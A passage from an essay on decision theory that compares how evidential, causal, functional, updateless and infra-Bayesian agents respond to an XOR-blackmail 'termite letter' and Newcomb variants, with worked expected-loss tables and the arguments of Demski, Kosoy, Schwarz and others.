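The agents' names also don't reliably indicate what they do in Newcomb's problem. Demski showed that LIEDT, the supposedly evidential agent, learns to take both boxes if the predictor uses the agent's own inductor and so can't predict the agent's act any better than the agent can. If the predictor knows the act itself, both agents take one box.

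Demski claims more generally, without proof, that both agents pay a perfect predictor and refuse to pay a fallible one. The claim holds for a predictor who knows no more about the agent than the agent knows about itself. But the agents still pay a predictor who foresees their exploration and makes occasional random errors, as long as he is right slightly more than 99% of the time.

### The law of logical causality

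Demski explains this behaviour with what he calls the law of logical causality. If learning of some event would change the probability an agent gives to its own act, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the act. After receiving the letter from a perfect predictor, an agent that learned there was a disaster could infer that it was going to refuse, so under this law it must treat the disaster as an effect of refusing. If the predictor knows only what the agent knows, the agent's self-knowledge screens off the disaster from its act, and the law doesn't apply.

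LICDT obeys the law because it learns about causes by experiment. It assumes that its exploratory acts are independent of everything they don't affect, so it treats anything that varies with them as an effect. This assumption is false when a predictor foresees the experiments, and LICDT can't correct the mistake because it has no other source of causal knowledge.

A defender of CDT could reply that LICDT doesn't really follow CDT, since any sensible picture of the world includes the fact that a payment can't undo a disaster. But an agent has to acquire that picture somehow, and LICDT was an attempt to say how an agent could learn it. Demski thinks LIEDT and LICDT are reasonable versions of EDT and CDT for agents that know their own policies, and that the two theories mostly coincide in this setting.

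He also admits that the law is only roughly stated, and suspects that it misleads agents when their environment responds to whether they are exploring. For example, a troll might blow up a bridge only if the agent crosses it while exploring. Every exploratory crossing would then end in an explosion, so the agent would never learn that it could cross safely by choosing to.

### Refusing because it expects to pay

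Demski later found that these agents can end up mostly refusing, for a reason he thinks is terrible. He considered a different exploration rule, under which an agent that predicts it will give one response with probability above 1 − *x* gives the other instead.

If disasters are much rarer than exploration, the agent gets a letter and pays in less than a fraction *x* of all rounds. Suppose it did so at least that often. A letter would then almost always mean that the agent was about to pay, because the only other reason for a letter is a disaster. The agent would learn this, so when it opened a letter it would be more than 1 − *x* sure that it would pay, and the rule would make it refuse. Letters would then come only with disasters, so the agent couldn't be getting letters and paying that often. In most rounds, the predictor works out that the agent would refuse and sends nothing.

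One can estimate where this ends up by assuming that the agent's credence on opening a letter is accurate and stays at the ceiling of 1 − *x*. With *p* for the chance of a disaster and *s* for the fraction of rounds in which the agent would pay if a letter came,

(1 − *p*)*s* / [(1 − *p*)*s* + *p*(1 − *s*)] = 1 − *x*.

If *p* is 1% and *x* is 10%, *s* is one in twelve. In 10,000 rounds the agent gets about 917 letters and pays 825 times, while an agent that always paid would pay 9,900 times. Across all rounds, including those without a letter, it would refuse more often than pay exactly when disasters are rarer than exploration. If it explored at a rate of only one in 1,000, *s* would be 91%, and the predictor would exploit it almost as much as a committed payer.

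This result is compatible with the earlier theorem, which concerns only the rounds when LICDT isn't exploring. An agent that plays chicken still prefers to pay after a letter, and does so when the rule allows. But the rule uses the agent's credence after the letter arrives, so the letter can trigger exploration, which makes the agent refuse. Most of these refusals occur only in the predictor's forecasts, and they prevent the letters from being sent.

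The agent saves money because it expects to pay, but this is not good evidence that it reasons well. The same rule does harm in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts a million in one box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing the money. If the agent kept seeing the million, it would become nearly certain of taking only that box, and the rule would then make it take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so after a while the agent never sees the million again. Demski thinks other exploration rules do only a little better against perfect predictors.

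### Learning from rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries acts and tracks the rewards, runs into similar trouble without any mathematics about self-reference. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study cases where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its act. One of their examples is a self-driving car that randomly chooses each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. The careful days go better because other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. But once everyone knows that these cars are always careful, people cut them off, and careful driving loses part of its advantage.

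Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each act in each situation and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy settles and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps meeting. A policy is ratifiable in a situation if every act it still takes there is among the best available, given that the learner has that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the policy but not the random choice of act. The only ratifiable policy is then to take both boxes, so the learner can't settle on the better policy of taking one.

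Suppose first that the predictor in the termite story foresees the learner's exploration. Whatever the learner's usual policy, paying after a letter arrives always costs $1,000 and refusing always costs $1,000,000, so it learns to pay and keeps paying. The more elaborate learner described in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) would probably do the same. It tests each of many hypotheses infinitely often and follows those that deliver the high rewards they predict. A hypothesis that recommends paying and predicts a loss of only $1,000 would be right every time.

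If the predictor foresees the learner's usual response but not its exploration, refusing is the only ratifiable policy, so it is the only policy the learner can settle on. Refusing is also the best policy here, so being limited to ratifiable policies doesn't reduce the learner's payoff, whereas in Newcomb's problem it does.

But the learner may never settle on one response. If it starts out refusing, every letter comes with termites, its exploratory payments cost $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and it keeps refusing. If it starts out paying, letters come only when the house is sound, so its exploratory refusals cost nothing. Refusing soon has the better average, so the learner switches. The predictor now expects it to refuse, so the next letter comes with termites. That refusal costs $1,000,000, and the learner switches back to paying. If it averages over all its past results, it needs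 about 1,000 free refusals to bring the average cost of refusing back below $1,000, and then the cycle repeats. As the theorem requires, the learner never settles on paying, but it pays in response to nearly every letter.

Bell and colleagues find that learners fail to settle in other problems too. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, so a learner that always favours one act, apart from exploration, can't settle. In rock-paper-scissors where losing hurts ten times as much as winning helps, their simulated learners swing between the three moves in longer and longer cycles. A homeowner whose predictor has a 1% advantage over her self-knowledge has no ratifiable act either, and a learner in her place would probably keep switching.

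This kind of training may also affect a language model's statements about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that after Kimi K2.6 was trained on games against copies of itself, its answers were more favorable to CDT, even in abstract discussion.

One remedy is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single acts. Bell and colleagues say that this would in principle avoid the problems they found, though they aren't sure how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. With a 1% chance of termites and a perfect predictor, a learner that averaged its losses over every round would eventually find that refusing is better by $990 per round on average. Because the rare million-dollar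 losses vary so much more than this, it would take roughly 80,000 rounds with each policy for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A learner that recorded termite damage and payments separately would detect the difference much sooner.

### Computations the agent can't forget

Choosing whole policies doesn't make LIEDT or LICDT updateless about everything. *Two Major Obstacles* describes a problem in which an agent knows a bit, either 0 or 1, that a much more powerful predictor doesn't know. The agent can take $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 if the bit is 0 and the $10 if it is 1.

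An agent built on a logical inductor takes the $10 either way. If it knows the bit is 0, it can't get the large reward, so it prefers $10 to $5. If it knows the bit is 1, it can't control what it would have done with a 0. It therefore misses the large reward, although it would have committed to the better policy if given the chance before learning the bit. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone who refuses to answer certain questions even when she has nothing to hide accepts a small social penalty, but her silence then reveals nothing when she does have a secret.

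A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior, in which the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and choose a response to each value. A logical inductor has no such prior. It has earlier prices, but they came from a market that had done less computation on every subject. An agent that went back to them to forget the bit could also lose the mathematics it needs to compare policies. Garrabrant says nobody knows how to combine updateless choice with uncertainty about mathematics.

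Over many rounds, the agent can use the 1% frequency of past disasters in place of a prior. It has no such frequency if the letter comes only once and concerns a fact unlike any other it has met. This hardly matters for a letter about termites, but in Demski's version the disaster can be a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't yet computed.

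## A repeated letter and an agent that plans for the worst case

The learners described so far learned to pay because they judged each response only by what followed it when a letter came. A learner that judges each policy by the largest loss it could bring can learn to refuse, even when the predictor is perfect. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with MIRI, and Alex Appel developed a theory of such learners called infra-Bayesianism.

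### Sets of probabilities

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. It learns well if one of them is true. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that often none of them is true, because the world is too complicated for any hypothesis the agent could work with. Predictors are a special case. To exactly predict someone who is predicting it, an agent would also have to predict itself, and it could then do the opposite of what it had predicted.

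In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, which means that the set contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy's example is an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others could be anything. The corresponding set contains every distribution that makes those zeros certain. A Bayesian who averaged over this set would also make definite predictions about the other bits, and those predictions could be badly wrong.

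Under a set of distributions, each policy has a range of expected losses. The agent chooses the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest. Suppose she knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 45%. She would pay at most $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and would want at least $45 to sell one.

She has a prior over these hypotheses and learns which to rely on. If her prior makes them learnable and one of them is true, her average loss will eventually be no higher than the lowest loss she could guarantee under that hypothesis. This holds for patient agents, who care about distant rounds almost as much as the next one.

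### The letter as a decision process

Modeling the letter also requires a way to represent a forecast that is never wrong. Infra-Bayesians use a "supra-POMDP", which generalizes the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in reinforcement learning. In a POMDP, the agent acts, a hidden state changes with known probabilities, and the agent observes only part of that state. In a supra-POMDP, the probabilities of what happens next come from a set of generalized distributions, each of which can have probabilities that add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the chance of a contradiction.

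For the letter, the hidden state consists of the policy the predictor has forecast and what the agent has observed in the current round. With a 1% chance of termites and the usual sums, a round goes as follows:

1. The predictor forecasts "pay" or "refuse". The agent has no probabilities for these, so she has to allow for both.
2. A letter arrives with probability 99% if the forecast is "pay" and 1% if it is "refuse".
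3. If a letter arrives and the agent responds as forecast, she loses $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing. If she responds differently, the process stops, because this combination is contradictory.
4. If no letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 if the forecast was "pay" and nothing if it was "refuse".
5. The next round begins with a new forecast, again unknown to the agent.

The model counts losses upward from zero, the best possible outcome. A contradiction adds no loss, so for the agent it is as good as the best outcome. The expected losses are:

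| Agent's policy | If the forecast is "pay" | If the forecast is "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Two of these entries involve a wrong forecast. If the predictor expects a payer to refuse, she has a 99% chance of a sound house and no letter, and a 1% chance of getting a letter and contradicting him by paying. Neither outcome costs her anything. If he expects a refuser to pay, she has a 99% chance of getting a letter and contradicting him by refusing, and a 1% chance of having termites and no letter, which accounts for the $10,000 entry.

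The agent therefore refuses. Her worst case is $990 better than a payer's, the same margin as in the updateless calculation, and the result holds for any number of rounds. A learner's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy under a hypothesis. If this model is among its hypotheses, the learner can keep its regret low only by learning to refuse.

Kosoy and Appel first represented perfect prediction by giving the agent an infinite reward, which they called Nirvana, whenever the predictor was wrong about her. A worst-case planner then ignores any forecast she would certainly defy. This formalizes Soares's idea that decisions make bad outcomes inconsistent.

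But the letter isn't a good test of this device. Suppose wrong forecasts have their ordinary consequences, so that a refuser with a sound house who gets a letter keeps her money, while a payer with termites who gets one loses $1,001,000. The worst cases are still $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing. In Newcomb's problem, the device does change the decision. With ordinary consequences, the worst case is an empty opaque box whatever the agent does, so she takes both boxes to get the $1,000. If wrong forecasts are contradictions, the worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so she takes one.

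The agent refuses only if the model treats a contradiction as a small loss. An agent who refuses but is forecast to pay runs into a contradiction 99% of the time. If the model counted each contradiction as a loss of more than $1,000 and at most the cost of the termites, refusing would have a worse worst case than paying, so she would pay.

### Updating on the letter

So far the agent has chosen her policy before the mail comes. Once she has the letter, she could update each distribution in her set separately and plan for the worst case again. Kosoy warns on AXRP that this obvious method isn't dynamically consistent, meaning an agent who uses it may abandon an earlier plan.

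The letter is an example. Given that it has arrived, the house is certainly sound if the forecast was "pay" and certainly infested if it was "refuse". Contradictions still count as zero loss, so her worst-case loss is $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. She therefore pays, as an EDT agent does.

Kosoy and Appel's update rule retains two more facts about each distribution: how likely it made the observation, and how much loss it predicted in the cases that the observation has now ruled out. For the letter, these are:

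| Forecast | Chance of a letter | Expected loss from cases without a letter | Total if she pays | Total if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | 99% | $10,000 | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| "Refuse" | 1% | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The worst cases are the same as before the letter came, so she still refuses. The $10,000 in the third column comes from cases where a payer has termites and gets no letter. An agent holding a letter knows she isn't in one of these cases, but she still counts them. A defender of EDT would object to this, as he would to an updateless agent's use of her prior.

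### Transparent boxes

The model handles the transparent version of Newcomb's problem less well. In this version, a perfect predictor puts the million in a box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An updateless agent adopts that policy and gets the million. An infra-Bayesian agent considers the possibility that the predictor has forecast that she would take both boxes. The million-dollar box would then be empty, so she would never see it full and could never prove him wrong. An empty box is therefore her worst case whatever she would have done with a full one, and she is indifferent between taking one box and taking both if she sees the million.

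Infra-Bayesians describe the difference between these problems with a condition called pseudocausality. An outcome is compatible with a policy if the agent acts in it as the policy prescribes. A problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy π\* such that any other policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π\* is also a best policy. So any worse policy has a possible outcome in which the agent does something that π\* forbids.

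In XOR blackmail, the optimal policy π\* is to refuse to pay. An agent whose policy is to pay sometimes gets a letter and pays, which π\* forbids, so the problem is pseudocausal. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. She gets at most $1,000, but everything she does is compatible with the policy of taking only the full box, so this problem is not pseudocausal.

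The letter stays pseudocausal if the homeowner can inspect her house first. Someone who pays only if she finds termites never gets a letter, so her actions are always consistent with a policy of refusing. Her expected loss is the same as a refuser's, so her policy is also optimal.

A theorem connects pseudocausality to learning. If a problem is pseudocausal, then as the agent becomes ever more patient, the smallest worst-case loss in the model approaches the smallest expected loss in the problem. Any policies that approach the optimum in the model also approach the optimum in the problem.

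The proof considers an agent who follows π\* in every round while an imaginary adversary picks the forecasts. Pseudocausality implies that any forecast that makes her do worse than the optimum in a round also carries some chance of a contradiction. A contradiction in any round cancels all the losses in that history, including earlier ones. If each harmful forecast leaves at most a fraction *α* of the probability on histories without a contradiction, *m* of them leave at most *α*^*m*. The adversary can therefore gain from only a limited number of harmful forecasts, which makes little difference to a patient agent.

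In XOR blackmail the agent doesn't need this patience, because even in a single round no forecast raises the loss from refusing above the optimal $10,000.

### Adding noise

Adding a little noise removes the difficulty with transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor also fills the box with probability *ε* when he forecasts that the agent would take both. If he wrongly forecasts this for an agent who would take only the full box, she now has a chance *ε* in each round of seeing the million and proving him wrong.

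This doesn't help in a single round, where both policies have the same worst case. Over *n* rounds, however, the probability that wrong forecasts about this agent are never contradicted is (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is 1%, that probability is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. An agent who would take both boxes doesn't benefit, because a forecast that she will do so is correct and never leads to a contradiction. Over enough rounds, taking only the full box therefore becomes the better policy and its worst-case loss approaches the true optimum, so this agent does better when the predictor is slightly unreliable.

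The same change can be made to the letter. Suppose the predictor's forecast is correct, but with probability *ε* he breaks his sending rule, either sending a letter he should have withheld or withholding one he should have sent. If *p*, the chance of termites, and *ε* are both 1%, the expected losses become:

| Agent's policy | If the forecast is "pay" | If the forecast is "refuse" | Worst case |
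|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,980.20 | $100 | $10,980.20 |
| Refuse | $9,900 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Refusing is better by $980.20, as it was in the updateless calculation with a 1% error rate. The figures would be the same if he followed his rule but made mistaken forecasts, because they depend only on how often each kind of agent gets a letter.

Even without noise, the letter can arrive under either forecast. For a refuser, noise only breaks the tie between the two forecasts, making the accurate one the worst case. Her worst-case loss is *pD* at every error rate, and a payer's is never lower, so noise can't give an agent that plans for the worst case a reason to pay.

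### A false hypothesis that fits what a payer sees

Kosoy had argued earlier, in a comment on Finnveden's (2019) post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, that an infra-Bayesian learner could do well without a complete model of the letter. The learner would only need a true hypothesis that left open when letters arrive but guaranteed the agent a certain average payoff if she refused. In the termite story, that payoff is a loss of $10,000 per round. A patient learner must eventually do at least this well. If she would pay in a fraction *f* of rounds, her average loss is $10,000 + $990*f*, so *f* has to shrink towards zero.

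The agent might also consider the hypothesis "if you pay, there will be no infestation". This is false as a causal claim, but no agent that pays ever sees it fail. The same pattern led the logical-inductor agents to pay.

Kosoy replies that this hypothesis guarantees too little to affect the agent's eventual behaviour. It leaves open whether a letter will arrive, she says, so it guarantees only a payoff of −*c*, the loss of the payment.

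This reply doesn't quite work with the usual termite figures. A refuser loses $10,000 per round on average, so a hypothesis that guaranteed a loss of at most $1,000 would look far more attractive than the true one. Kosoy's comparison requires the payment to exceed the average damage. The payment does exceed the average damage in the stock-market story ($100 million against $0.6 million) and in Demski's version (1 unit against 0.02).

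One can still defend her conclusion for the termite letter. Read literally, the false hypothesis covers only rounds in which the agent pays, and she can't pay if no letter comes. It allows termites in every other round, so the worst-case loss is still $1,000,000. Adding the claim that houses are always sound when no letter comes would reduce that loss to $1,000. But a payer would soon discover that this claim is false, because in 1% of rounds she has termites and gets no letter.

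A version that allowed for those rounds would match a payer's experience, but it would put her average loss at $10,990. No hypothesis that gives a payer a lower average loss can keep fitting what she observes. The true hypothesis guarantees a refuser an average loss of $10,000, so it beats every hypothesis that continues to fit a payer's observations.

This argument depends on averages over many rounds. A homeowner who will get only one letter has no time to find out which hypothesis fits, so her choice depends on her prior.

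### Disambiguative decision theory

In 2025, at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, Kosoy presented a simpler formalism that does without hidden states. She calls the resulting theory "disambiguative decision theory" (DDT). The agent has a single belief *B*, a set of generalized distributions over everything that might happen, including her own acts. To evaluate a policy π, she ignores the loss from every outcome in which she acts against π, then finds the largest expected loss that remains:

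Loss(π) = max over *θ* in *B* of Σ *θ*(*h*) · 1π(*h*) · *L*(*h*).

The sum runs over possible histories *h*, *L*(*h*) is the loss in *h*, and 1π(*h*) is 1 if the agent's acts in *h* are compatible with π and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest result. Her belief leaves open which policy she follows, and the factor 1π removes this ambiguity.

For the letter, *B* contains the probabilities that a payer faces, those that a refuser faces, and everything between them. The formula gives the same worst-case expected losses as the supra-POMDP, $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing. DDT therefore recommends refusing by the same $990 margin as FDT and UDT.

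Kosoy proves that DDT and FDT agree after enough repetitions of any problem that meets the condition described above as pseudocausality. She now calls that condition "stability" and uses "pseudocausal" for a stricter one, under which outcomes can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. The letter meets the stricter condition as long as the chance of termites is neither 0 nor 1. If termites were impossible, a refuser would never get a letter, but only because she would refuse to pay if she got one. Kosoy considers the stricter condition natural because real agents are never certain which problem they face, so an agent who observes something she thought impossible should conclude that she is in a different problem.

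She also gives a formal reason why EDT agrees with FDT about Newcomb's problem but not about the letter. She calls a problem "formally causal" if any two policies assign the same probability to every outcome compatible with both, and EDT is sure to match FDT only in such problems. Newcomb's problem is trivially formally causal, since no outcome is compatible with both taking one box and taking two. The letter problem is not, because the outcome "termites and no letter" is compatible with both paying and refusing but has a 1% chance for a payer and no chance for a refuser.

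FDT requires a separate probability distribution for each policy, describing what would follow if the agent's procedure selected it, and Kosoy doubts that anyone can say precisely what these distributions mean. The UDT formula given earlier requires something similar for its term *M*(*f*, *E*). A DDT agent needs only the belief *B*, which she might be able to learn. In the letter example, though, *B* is built from the same distributions that FDT uses, so DDT's agreement with FDT adds little independent evidence that refusing is right.

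Kosoy suggests asking whether agents would benefit from binding themselves in advance, partly to avoid treating FDT as the standard. In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent would benefit from binding itself, while a DDT agent refuses to pay even without doing so.

Kosoy acknowledges that adding the same amount to every loss can change DDT's recommendation, because the ignored outcomes still count as zero. The recommendation doesn't change in the letter problem, because adding any positive amount raises both worst cases equally. As the added amount grows, DDT approaches an "idealized" version that doesn't need repeated rounds to find a policy that is optimal by FDT's standard in stable problems. But Kosoy thinks this version is incompatible with learning, because a tiny change in a probability can abruptly change its recommendation.

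On AXRP, Kosoy says that nobody had formally defined updateless decision theory (UDT) in mathematical terms before infra-Bayesianism. UDT and DDT don't always agree. In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, UDT recommends taking only the full box, while DDT is indifferent.

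## What refusing shows about updateless decision theory

If a homeowner receives a letter from a perfect predictor and refuses to pay, her house has termites. Updateless decision theory recommends refusing because people who pay when their houses are sound waste $1,000. But her house isn't sound, so she could fairly ask why she should care about a loss in a situation she isn't in.

### The letter has already come

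In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes this complaint about a case of ordinary blackmail. Someone can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The victim is certain she will never face this choice again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Under FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who is already being blackmailed, and he calls the advice insane.

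One can say the same about the termite letter, since a homeowner who holds it can no longer choose not to receive it. But it doesn't follow that she should pay. A CDT agent also treats the letter as a settled fact, and she refuses because paying the $1,000 won't change anything about her house. Paying follows only if one adds EDT's premise that she should choose the act that is the best evidence of a sound house. So the complaint applies to the updateless agent's reason for refusing, and she could drop that reason and still refuse.

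The agent replies that the predictor predicted her response to the letter before deciding whether to send it, so she has to count what that response would cost her if the house were sound. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless agent as acting as if it can't tell whether it is really making an observation or only appears in somebody's prediction.

Schwarz's readers put a similar argument to him, that the person facing the blackmailer might be merely hypothetical and that her decision determines whether she is. He answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. He thinks he understands the idea behind the argument, but he finds no reason in it to think that this matters to rational choice. The two sides agree on what to do about the termite letter, but I doubt that either can persuade the other on this point.

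### Which payers and which refusers

With a perfect predictor and a 1% chance of termites, the earlier comparison of payers and refusers looks like this for 1,000 people on each side:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | lose $10.99 million in all | lose $10 million in all |
| People with a letter | 990 people, $1,000 each | 10 people, $1,000,000 each |

An evidentialist thinks the second row should count. The homeowner knows she has a letter, and a comparison that includes people without one ignores that. We don't normally advise people to ignore what they know about their own case. A patient who tests positive wants to know how treatment works out for others who tested positive, and the average for the whole town is of little use to her.

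The updateless agent can accept the medical example and deny that the letter resembles it, because a homeowner's willingness to pay helps determine whether she gets a letter, while a patient's willingness to take the treatment doesn't determine whether she tests positive. The second row therefore compares sound houses with infested ones.

A causalist would make a third comparison, between payers and refusers who both have letters and whose houses are in the same state. With a perfect predictor there are no such pairs. With a 1% error rate and 10,000 people on each side, there are:

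| People with a letter | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound house | 9,801 people, $1,000 each | 99 people, nothing |
| Infested house | 1 person, $1,001,000 | 99 people, $1,000,000 each |
| Average loss | about $1,102 | $500,000 |

Among people who get the letter, refusers do $1,000 better than payers whether their houses are sound or infested, yet they do far worse on average. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because nearly all the payers with letters have sound houses. If the choice doesn't affect whether a house is infested, the usual advice is to compare sound houses with sound and infested with infested, which favours refusing. An EDT agent will answer that she doesn't know whether her house is infested, and that her choice is evidence about it.

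Schwarz's preferred test is close to this third comparison. He would look at which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he doesn't think such averages are an adequate test. He also admits that he can't prove his own test is better.

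### Arguments from wealth

Evidentialists were the first to defend a decision theory by how much money its followers make, arguing that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to leave with a million dollars. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, discusses Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's version of this argument. He thinks it shows little, because for almost any two theories there are cases where the first does better on average than the second. He also gives a case with choices at different times in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

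Isaacs and Levinstein turn the argument against EDT using the case of John, the prisoner who can pay $1 on seeing a red light to make any later light red too. They argue that non-payers do better on average than payers and that everyone can see this, so not paying is foreseeably better and EDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option. The same reasoning applies to the termite letter if one averages over all homeowners, but if one averages only over people with letters, it implies that refusing is the foreseeably worse option.

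John's case makes it harder for evidentialists to appeal to this second kind of average. Suppose 1,000 Johns pay and 1,000 don't, and the captors torture 500 in each group. The non-payers see 1,000 red lights in total, 900 of them before torture. The payers see 1,090 red lights, 945 of them before torture. The 90 extra lights lower the share that precede torture from 90% to about 87%, but the payers have spent $1,090 without preventing any torture. A policy of paying the termite predictor has a similar effect on a larger scale, since payers get 990 letters and refusers get ten, but the number of infested houses is the same.

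Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer whose biotech company warns her a day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. EDT doesn't recommend paying the fee, because the risk of a migraine is the same either way. But once a warning arrives, she would be glad to learn that she had paid it. They argue that John pays now to get evidence that he paid earlier.

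They think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence that EDT manages the news, because FDT and cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box, and neither picks acts for their value as news. Cohesive decision theory is the view on which an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life. XOR blackmail is better evidence, in their view, because EDT's recommendation there differs from those of both CDT and FDT. They regard John's case as better still, partly because he tampers directly with the signal he then reads.

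### How evidentialists can answer

Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed prefers to keep that label for theories that would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance with a pill that makes everything seem fantastic, and they agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill. The homeowner who pays isn't fooling herself either, since with a perfect predictor her house really is sound. So EDT isn't recommending self-deception, but she has still paid $1,000 when her house was already sound.

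Ahmed also replies to a case by the philosopher Ian Wells in which EDT's followers are guaranteed to end up poorer than CDT's. He argues that the two kinds of agent don't face the same decision problem, because they have different expectations about their own behaviour, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept this. An evidentialist could say the same about the letter, since someone who is sure she will refuse takes it as a sign of termites and someone who is sure she will pay takes it as a sign of a sound house. But the reply is weaker here, because the payer still does worse across the whole population when both agents have the same doubts about themselves and the predictor's error rates don't depend on those doubts.

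A reader's comment on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* points out that blackmail is a kind of attack, and that an attacker who hated causal decision theorists could make CDT look just as bad. Schwarz makes the same point about FDT, whose followers would do badly if someone punished them for using it. I think this counts against Yudkowsky's looser sending rule, which lets the predictor pick out EDT agents and write only to them. Under the strict rule, the predictor must treat all payers alike, whatever theory they follow.

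Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude targeted attacks by comparing theories only on "fair" dilemmas, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that dilemma. Schwarz doubts that fairness can be defined without favouring one side. If "depends" covers evidence, EDT will often do better than its rivals. If it covers only what an agent can causally affect, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. The termite letter isn't fair by that standard either, because most of the possible loss depends on the termites.

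He also describes a case in which FDT agents do badly without anyone attacking them. A man knows that having a child would make his life miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT he therefore has the child, and his life is much worse than a CDT agent's would be.

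Evidentialists also have cases against CDT. Ahmed has described bets on the past and on the laws of nature that are meant to show CDT giving bad advice. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz says he shares Ahmed's intuition about the bet on the laws but not about the bet on the past. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT and Ahmed's examples support EDT, so getting all of them right requires a new theory. If Kment is right, one bad result with a termite letter is a reason to amend EDT, but not a reason to adopt any particular rival.

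### When the reader of the letter might be a simulation

An EDT agent might also have her own reason to refuse. *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein 2017) argues, much as Aaronson does, that an agent whom the predictor simulates can't be sure she isn't the simulation. A simulated person who could tell she was simulated would be no use for the forecast. Treutlein says this uncertainty makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless", because she no longer knows her exact position in the thought experiment.

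Whether it makes the homeowner refuse depends on what she infers from seeing a letter. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation of her reading the letter, and the simulated homeowner cares about the real one's money. Then at least the simulated homeowner reads a letter, whether or not the house has termites.

According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, evidence about who she is or what time it is shouldn't change her probabilities for what the world is like. On this view, she has learned only that somebody in her position reads a letter, which was certain anyway, so her probability of termites stays at 1% whether she pays or refuses. She refuses because paying would add $990 to her expected loss, as in the updateless calculation.

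On a rival view, she should give more weight to a possibility the more often someone in it has her experience. If she pays, two people read a letter when the house is sound and one when it is infested, so her chance of termites is about 0.5%. If she refuses, two people read it when the house is infested and one when it is sound, so the chance is about 2%. Her expected loss is then about $6,000 if she pays and $19,800 if she refuses, so she pays. Extra simulations bring the two chances closer together. With the usual sums, she would pay if the predictor ran up to 19 simulations and refuse if he ran more.

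EDT avoids paying in John's original case if he accepts the same thesis, because his chance of torture on seeing red is then about 84% whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein concede this, so they vary the brightness of the lights. One light is always bright and the other dim, so John never has the same experience twice and the thesis makes no difference. They add that most philosophers who work on such problems reject the thesis anyway. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends evidentialists who do draw conclusions about the world from their own place in it, and those evidentialists can't rely on a single simulation to give them a reason not to pay.

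Much also depends on how the predictor works. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers how different simulation schemes might change the way EDT and CDT agents reason. A predictor who generalizes from people he has met, or who proves things about a program without running it, doesn't simulate the homeowner, so she knows she is real and Treutlein's argument doesn't apply.

### A demand that CDT agents pay

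CDT agents refuse to pay even though they update on the letter and never consult the policy they would have chosen earlier. Refusing therefore can't show that agents ought to be updateless. Under UDT, unlike CDT, agents should stick to a good policy even when breaking it would now bring about a better result. The termite letter doesn't test this difference, because keeping the $1,000 both follows the good policy and has the better effects.

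Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail does call for updatelessness. It has the same honest researcher and stock-trading agent as their version of the letter, but here the researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. The researcher is risk-averse and will release it only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

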